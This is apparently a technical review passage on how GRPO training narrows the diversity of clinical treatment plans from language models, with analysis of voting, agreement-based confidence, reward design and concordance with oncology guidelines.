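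GRPO lowered token entropy in one study and raised it in another. The choice of measure can't explain the difference, since both studies measured token entropy, but one possible reason is that they started from different models. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off began with very low token entropy, which could fall only a little but could rise a lot as the model learned to write longer solutions. Starting models also differ in how much diversity earlier training has removed. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference training.

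Problem difficulty may also matter, since a policy that already gets most problems right tends to narrow sooner. The model in Rath and colleagues' experiment already solved more than half of the arithmetic problems in a single attempt, while Kim and colleagues used a much broader set of mathematics problems. This explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly, because neither study varied difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

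The training settings differed too. Kim and colleagues set GRPO's upper clipping limit at 28%, the same value that made entropy rise in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and updated the model several times per batch. Rath and colleagues used 20% and updated it once. With a single update per batch, the policy being updated is still the one that generated the rollouts, so the clipping limit has practically no effect. Clipping could therefore account for some of the rise in Kim and colleagues' runs but is unlikely to have caused the fall in Rath and colleagues'.

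Most of the evidence on model size concerns other kinds of training. Springer and colleagues found greater losses in larger released models, but those models had other training besides reinforcement learning. Nicolicioiu and colleagues repeated their graph experiment at different model sizes, and self-distillation consistently gave the least variety. To find out whether GRPO narrows larger models more, researchers would need to train several sizes from one family on the same problems with the same settings.

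Sampling temperature explains only part of the narrowing. Rath and colleagues report that Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, which reduced but did not eliminate the trained model's disadvantage at large numbers of attempts. Springer and colleagues likewise found that raising the temperature of an ordinary fine-tuned model beyond a certain point made its stories worse without making them more varied.

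## When the favoured branch departs from the guideline

For the invented patient, policies P and Q have the same entropy, but 5% of P's rollouts and 90% of Q's depart from the guideline, compared with 50% of the reference policy's. Training has therefore made the first answer a doctor sees much safer under P and much more dangerous under Q. Several common safeguards are also less effective under Q, because they work best when a model's bad answers are rare.

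### Asking several times

One safeguard is to request several plans and let a doctor choose among them. If a policy's discordant share is $d$, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts include at least one concordant plan is $1-d^n$. Another safeguard is a majority vote. The chance that most of five rollouts are discordant is

$$10d^3(1-d)^2 + 5d^4(1-d) + d^5.$$

| Five rollouts for the invented patient | Reference | P | Q |
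|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is concordant | 97% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| The majority is discordant | 50% | 0.1% | 99% |
| At least four follow the same plan | 7% | 88% | 88% |

Under Q, a doctor who reads five plans will usually find none acceptable. It takes 29 rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one acceptable plan, compared with five under the reference policy. Voting favours whichever branch is already more common, so it cuts P's discordant rate from 5% to 0.1% but raises Q's from 90% to 99%.

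These figures don't account for sampling error in the shares observed over forty rollouts. The 95% interval for Q's discordant share is 76% to 97%, so the chance of finding at least one concordant plan among five could be from 13% to 74%.

A real voting system has no labels showing which plans are concordant, so it selects the most common plan. With five rollouts and ties broken at random, the selected plan is discordant 44% of the time for the reference policy and 99% of the time for Q. With a hundred rollouts, the vote would select plan A for the reference policy about 90% of the time, because A's share is 35% and the next most common plan's is 25%. Voting can therefore help a varied policy whose most common plan is concordant, even if half its rollouts are discordant, but it can't help Q, whose most common plan is the discordant plan D.

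Checking each plan against the guideline works better, but its reliability also depends on the policy. Suppose a checking program passes every concordant plan and wrongly passes 5% of discordant ones. Among the plans that pass, 0.3% are discordant under P, 5% under the reference policy and 31% under Q. The share is highest under Q because Q produces far more discordant plans, even though the checker is equally accurate in all three cases.

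A language model could do the checking, and some evidence suggests that models recognise guideline advice more reliably than they apply it. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 32,155 recommendations in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. The models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations when these were already applied in a conversation, but followed only 22% to 63% when they had to give the advice themselves. The newest model dates from August 2025, so current models probably score higher. If the gap persists, asking a model to check a finished plan could catch errors that it makes when writing one.

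### Why agreement looks like confidence

Many systems treat agreement between rollouts as a sign that the answer is reliable. One example is semantic entropy, where a wide spread of meanings is a warning. This is reasonable when a model's mistakes scatter over many wrong answers, because any one wrong answer then seldom repeats.

Suppose a hospital sends a case to a specialist unless at least four of five rollouts follow the same plan. The invented patient's case would go to a specialist 93% of the time under the reference policy, but only 12% of the time under either P or Q. When at least four of the reference policy's rollouts agree, the shared plan follows the guideline about three times in four. Under Q, the shared plan is almost always plan D, so the chemotherapy plan would usually go ahead without specialist review.

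The agreement rate is the same for P and Q, so it can't help a doctor tell which policy is in use. Five rollouts are drawn independently, but from the same learned probabilities. Their agreement shows what the policy usually recommends for this patient, much as asking one doctor five times shows what that doctor believes. A second opinion needs a source whose mistakes are at least partly different, such as another doctor or a check against the guideline.

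Developers can test whether agreement among rollouts still indicates, after reinforcement learning, that a plan follows the guideline. Among cases where nearly all rollouts agree, they would compare the share of plans that depart from the guideline before and after training. An increase would show that a confidence threshold chosen for the reference policy is no longer safe.

### The same error in many patients

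Concentrated errors also tend to repeat across patients who share a feature. Suppose a scattered model gives every patient a discordant plan in 10% of rollouts, while a concentrated model gives 10% of patients a discordant plan in every rollout and never gives one to the rest. Both models have an average error rate of 10%, but a majority vote over five rollouts cuts the scattered model's rate to 0.9% and leaves the concentrated model's unchanged.

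Mismatch-repair deficiency could define such a group. It affects about 5% of patients whose colorectal cancer has spread, or 50 in every 1,000. If Q treated all 50 like the invented patient, about 45 would receive a discordant plan. Average concordance would still be 95.5% if every other patient's plan followed the guideline. A doctor who sees only one such patient a year would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

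Concentration makes these errors easier to find in advance. A single rollout on the right test patient exposes Q's error 90% of the time, whereas a rare error could take hundreds of rollouts to find. Once developers know about a repeated error, they can write a specific test for it. This advantage depends on having the right patients in the test set, so a more concentrated policy needs to be tested on more types of patients.

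### A lenient reward and over-treatment

*RadOncReason* (Teshome, 2025) gives an example of how a reward can lead a model away from guidelines. It is a student project for a Stanford course, so it deserves little weight. Teshome trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write radiotherapy plans and scored them with a program based on the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres.

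For prostate cancer, those guidelines recommend more intensive treatment for patients at higher risk. A lenient version of the scoring program checked only whether the dose fell within a broad range, whatever the patient's risk. A policy trained on this score and a reward for individual reasoning steps began assigning lower-risk patients the high-risk treatment, which was 80 gray of radiation over 40 sessions, long-term hormone therapy and radiation to the pelvic lymph nodes. The policy's average concordance score was 0.789.

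The risk-aware version gave each part of a plan full credit if it suited the patient's risk group, 0.3 if it was valid only for a different group, and zero otherwise. Policies trained with GRPO on this score no longer over-treated. They averaged 1.000 on 50 held-out patients over three training seeds, with or without a reward for reasoning steps. The supervised model they started from had scored 0.970.

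The explanation is plausible, since a reward that doesn't account for risk wouldn't train a model to adjust treatment to it. But the lenient run's score needs confirmation, because the run is missing from the project's main results table and the score matches, to three decimal places, that of a different training method under the risk-aware reward.

Models with similar average concordance scores can also differ in how many of their plans depart from the guideline. Two other models in *RadOncReason* averaged 0.778 and 0.789, but the first scored below 0.9 on every patient and the second on only 48% of them. One model's doses averaged about 1 gray too low, and the other's about 1 gray too high. A safety report therefore needs to include how many plans depart from the guideline and in which direction.

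An earlier run on ten cancer sites seemed to show over-treatment of bladder and endometrial cancer, but the result didn't replicate. Retraining with three seeds produced near-perfect scores, and Teshome attributes the original result to an undertrained model. The three retrained models gave identical outputs, character for character, so they may provide little more evidence than a single run.

The project also includes a decision tree of six rollouts for one patient with oesophageal cancer. Most rollouts took the favoured branch, which scored about 0.50 because it lacked the reference plan's chemotherapy entry. A branch that included the entry scored 1.00. Part of the gap may come from how the model filled in the form, since the lower-scoring plans already described combined chemotherapy and radiation.

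Reading the model's reasoning may not protect a doctor from such errors. When Teshome shuffled the reasoning steps, the GRPO model trained on outcomes alone changed its plan in only 2% of cases. This suggests the written reasoning had little influence on the plan, but shuffling is a weak test because the same facts remain in the text. Changing a fact, such as the patient's risk group, would be a stronger test.

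### What the colon cancer results can show

Chen and colleagues studied a more realistic task, but they don't report how often each plan appeared. They instructed their judge to compare each recommendation with the documented treatment and to lower the score slightly for an equivalent regimen unless the model clearly justified it.

Four oncologists completed the same task for 34 test patients and averaged 2.9 out of 5 for treatment choice, while the GDPO-trained Llama model averaged 3.4. The model may have scored higher because it made better choices, or because it had trained on the choices of doctors at the hospital that supplied the test cases. A score based on one documented plan can't distinguish between these explanations.

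The published averages allow a rough calculation of spread. Chen and colleagues sampled three rollouts per test patient and reported the mean reward and the best reward of the three. Subtracting the mean from the best gives the values below, which the study doesn't report.

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.214 | 0.095 | 0.109 |
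| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.162 | 0.288 | 0.238 |

The gap more than halved for Llama and roughly halved for GLM, as it would if their rollouts had become more alike, but it rose for Qwen. The gap is only a weak proxy for plan diversity, because three rollouts with different plans have no gap if they earn the same reward, and three rollouts with the same plan have a large gap if one gathers information badly.

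Unfinished rollouts also distort the comparison. A rollout that ends without a recommendation loses 0.4, and the share of Llama's rollouts that ended this way fell from 14% before training to 4% with GRPO and 1% with GDPO. Every patient had at least one complete rollout out of three, so this penalty widened the gap mostly before training. The drop in unfinished rollouts explains about half of the fall in Llama's gap under either method.

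The same problem probably explains much of Qwen's increase. Before training, Qwen finished only 14% of its rollouts, so all three often failed and scored similarly badly. After GRPO it finished 44%, and a mixture of finished and unfinished rollouts produces a large gap in scores. Each result also comes from a single training run, and three rollouts often miss the less common plans.

The number of queries also doesn't show whether a policy skipped the mismatch repair result. On test patients, GRPO cut Llama's average from 9.0 queries to 4.3, while GDPO raised it to 11.2, and both methods improved the information-gathering score. A policy that skipped mismatch repair could still improve on average if it became more efficient for other patients. To check, researchers would need to count how often each policy retrieved that result and then label the treatments in the saved rollouts.

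### When the right procedure becomes hard to sample

Murphy and Saenz provide more direct evidence that a model's average reward can improve while it loses a good procedure. Their models question a simulated patient and then choose an action, and each question lowers the reward by 0.03. Because the simulator's rules are known, a program can calculate the best strategy exactly. The measure *support@k* is the fraction of cases in which at least one of $k$ rollouts gets a reward within 0.03 of the best strategy's.

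For one high-risk patient, the best strategy obtained four findings before starting emergency treatment and earned 0.83. A model trained with GRPO on outcomes alone most often (in 6 of 12 rollouts) asked one question and then admitted the patient, earning 0.17. Like Q, the model committed to a plan before obtaining the information that would have changed that plan.

In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz started with a supervised model trained on few high-risk examples, then tried to repair it with reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for 14 high-risk cases, with 12 rollouts per case.

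| Model | Average reward | support@12 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | −0.285 | 1.00 |
| GRPO with credit for informative questions | 0.092 | 0.14 |
| GRPO with separate training for questioning and deciding | 0.040 | 0.36 |

Both methods improved the typical rollout but made near-optimal rollouts much rarer. With credit for informative questions, only 2 of the 14 cases had any near-optimal rollouts in twelve attempts, or about a 1.3% chance per rollout if the chance were the same in every case. The size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment used synthetic patients and one training run per method. The result still shows why researchers should measure how often good procedures appear as well as the average reward.

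A model can have high support and still be unreliable. A procedure that appears in 22% of rollouts will appear at least once in twelve rollouts about 95% of the time. The supervised model had perfect support on these cases even though its average reward was negative. Support@k therefore shows whether the rollouts contain a procedure that further training could reinforce or a good selection method could pick, while the discordant share shows what a user who asks once is likely to get.

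### Rewarding more than one route

Bhatt and Zitnik address path multiplicity, the existence of several valid routes to one answer, with a training method called GUIDER. For each patient, the model writes four candidate sequences of clinical decisions. GUIDER gives more weight to candidates that cover more of the guideline's annotated sequence, then measures how many words each one shares with the sequence in the rollout. The weighted result is a process reward $R_{\text{proc}}$. The total reward is

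$$R = R_{\text{ans}}\,(1 + 0.2\,R_{\text{proc}}),$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A well-reasoned route to a wrong answer therefore earns nothing.

The table compares three ways of training the same model on MedGUIDE, a set of cancer questions based on guidelines. Adherence measures how well the model's reasoning follows the guideline.

| Training | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
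|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and GRPO on answers only | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO on answers and one annotated route | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Training on answers alone left the model's reasoning much less consistent with guidelines than its accuracy would suggest. Training on one annotated route improved adherence but reduced accuracy. GUIDER did best on both. However, GUIDER also trains the model to write the annotated sequences during reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using several routes.

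GUIDER still favours the annotated route. Suppose two valid candidates have no words in common, and one covers three quarters of the annotated steps while the other covers one quarter. With the paper's weighting temperature of 0.2 and a coverage scale of 1, a rollout that copies the first candidate earns about 37 times as much process reward as one that copies the second. A valid route that covers none of the annotated steps earns nothing as a candidate.

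GUIDER also allows only one correct answer. If that answer were pembrolizumab, the method could reward several ways of reaching plan A for the invented patient but no way of reaching plan B. Treatment planning needs a reward that accepts several treatments as well as several lines of reasoning. Bhatt and Zitnik don't measure the spread of repeated rollouts, so their results don't show whether GUIDER preserves diversity.

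### Consistency, justified departures and human care

Two patients with the same disease, health and preferences should generally receive the same advice, and a doctor would have good reason to distrust a tool that changed its recommendation each time it was run on the same case.

Two good sources of advice can still disagree often. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* compares Watson for Oncology, IBM's decision-support system, with a hospital's panel of specialists for 69 patients. The panel's choices followed NCCN guidelines in 97.1% of cases and Watson's in 88.4%, but their chemotherapy recommendations matched in only 46.4%. So for at least 39% of patients, the two recommendations differed even though both followed the guidelines. Agreement rose to 87.0% when Watson's "for consideration" options also counted.

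Guidelines also allow exceptions. For example, a patient with a transplanted organ may be given chemotherapy instead of a checkpoint inhibitor, which could cause the immune system to attack the organ. Patients may refuse the recommended treatment or be too ill for it. A departure should be labelled justified if the patient's record contains a recognised reason for it and the model used that reason. A policy that departs from the guideline in the same way for every patient is unlikely to be responding to such reasons.

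Human care often departs from guidelines too, but the rate depends heavily on how departure is defined. Lyu and colleagues cite *NCCN Guideline Concordance in Colon and Rectal Cancer Patients* (Robinson, Kaiser and Lark, 2025) for their 25% figure for colorectal cancer, but that study's abstract reports that 12% of patients in a large health system did not receive care that met the major quality indicators. That citation alone therefore doesn't justify using 25% as a baseline.

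Other studies do report rates near 25%. In *Adherence to stage specific treatment guidelines for patients*, 28% of 173,243 US patients treated for colon cancer between 2003 and 2007 did not receive the treatment that NCCN guidelines recommended. The rate was 4% for stage I disease but 64% for high-risk stage II. *Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines and Colorectal Cancer Survival* followed 1,050 patients in Spain, and 25.3% of them received care that met fewer than three quarters of the guideline indicators. Care could miss several indicators and still include the recommended drugs.

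Rates are lower in *Nonadherence to Multimodality Cancer Treatment Guidelines in the United States*, which covers five cancers that often need a combination of treatments. About 9% of 178,005 patients received treatment that did not follow the guidelines. The rate was 10% for rectal cancer and 21% for cervical cancer. Together, these studies make rates of roughly 10% to 30% plausible for colorectal cancer, though rates vary widely with the cancer's stage and the definition used.

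These departures matter because patients who receive guideline-concordant cancer care tend to live longer (Chan, Palis and colleagues, 2024, *Association of commission on cancer accreditation with receipt of guideline‐concordant care*). Part of this difference in survival may arise because frail patients are more likely to need an exception. A model should therefore not aim for perfect concordance, but one that departs from guidelines less often than doctors do could still improve care.

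A human rate across many patients isn't comparable with Q's 90% for one patient. If 25% of patients receive discordant treatment, some of those departures will be justified, and another doctor might disagree with the rest, but asking Q again gives nearly the same distribution of answers. Human errors can also cluster, and Robinson and colleagues found the highest rates of discordant care in one county. The fairest comparison would use the same patients for several doctors and several rollouts, and apply the same labels to both.

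### Reporting spread, discordance and harm

For each patient, a useful report gives the spread of plans, the share that depart from the guideline, and the severity of the likely harm, both before and after tuning. Clinicians should grade the severity of each departure without knowing which policy produced the plan. On a simple two-level scale, a departure is minor if it is unlikely to affect the outcome much and serious if it could shorten the patient's life or cause lasting injury.

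The table applies this format to the invented patient and to a second patient who differs only in having a transplanted kidney. The plans are the same for both patients, on the assumption that neither policy takes the transplant into account. For the transplant patient, immunotherapy is a serious departure. Chemotherapy without the required mismatch-repair result is a minor one, because the drugs are right.

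| Patient | Policy | Effective number of plans | Top plan and share | Discordant | Seriously discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reference | 4.54 | A, 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Original | P | 1.64 | A, 88% | 5% | 5% |
| Original | Q | 1.64 | D, 88% | 90% | 90% |
| With transplant | Reference | 4.54 | A, 35% | 90% | 50% |
| With transplant | P | 1.64 | A, 88% | 100% | 95% |
| With transplant | Q | 1.64 | D, 88% | 100% | 10% |

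For the transplant patient, P and Q have the same effective number of plans and the same discordant share, but P is far more dangerous, which only the severity column shows. The pair of patients also shows that P's good result for the original patient doesn't make P safe in general. Test sets should include such pairs, where one fact in the record ought to change the treatment.

Each row also needs the number of rollouts, the sampler settings, the guideline's name and date, and an interval for each share. With forty rollouts, the interval for P's 5% discordant share on the original patient runs from about 1% to 17%. Justified departures and rollouts without a recommendation should each have their own column.

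A study with hundreds of patients can't print every row in its main text, but an average alone would hide the patients at greatest risk. The study should also report how many patients' most common plan was seriously discordant before and after training, because a large enough vote would select the harmful plan for exactly these patients. A clinician should individually review the rows with the largest increases in serious discordance.

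### Choosing between a better reward and more diversity

If training raises the seriously discordant share, the first thing to fix is the reward. More diversity alone would be a poor remedy for Q, because general methods for increasing variety make neglected plans more likely whether they are good or bad. If a single token determined the plan, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 would lower Q's discordant share for the original patient from 90% to 72%, still higher than the reference policy's. The same change would raise P's share from 5% to 21%.

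The decision tree helps identify which behaviour the reward should change. Q's main failure is not asking about mismatch repair, so a better reward would penalise recommending treatment without that result. Murphy and Saenz tested extra credit for informative questions in a simulated task of choosing an anticoagulant dose, where the best strategy asked about 2.8 questions. With a credit weight of 0.1, the models came close to that number, averaging 2.7 questions, but they averaged only 1.2 with a weight of 0.03 and asked needless questions with a weight of 0.2, averaging 4.1.

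If the policy has the right information but chooses the wrong treatment, the scoring of treatments needs to be improved. The risk-aware score in *RadOncReason*, for example, adds a clinical condition that the original score left out. Developers should also check that the training data contain enough patients for whom the condition matters. A model that almost never produces the right plan may need supervised examples before reinforcement learning.

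More diversity is the better goal when the discordant share is low but acceptable options have disappeared. This is the case with P for the original patient, for whom plan B has become rare. Any reward for variety should then apply only to concordant plans.

Sometimes a fairer reward is enough to protect those options. Lyu and colleagues give 1 point for the right type of treatment and up to 0.5 more for matching the drugs in the annotated plan. If the annotated plan were pembrolizumab, plan A would score 1.5 and plan B 1.0, because the two share no drugs. Scoring each rollout against every acceptable regimen and keeping the highest score would give both plans 1.5, so the reward would no longer favour either.

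A model can also offer choice by listing all the acceptable treatments in one answer, without random variation between rollouts. Lyu and colleagues tested this with broad treatment types such as surgery and chemotherapy, and their model gave exactly the same set as the oncologists in 73 of 79 cases. If a policy always listed plans A and B for the original patient and explained the trade-off, it would be fully concentrated, but every doctor would see both options after asking once.
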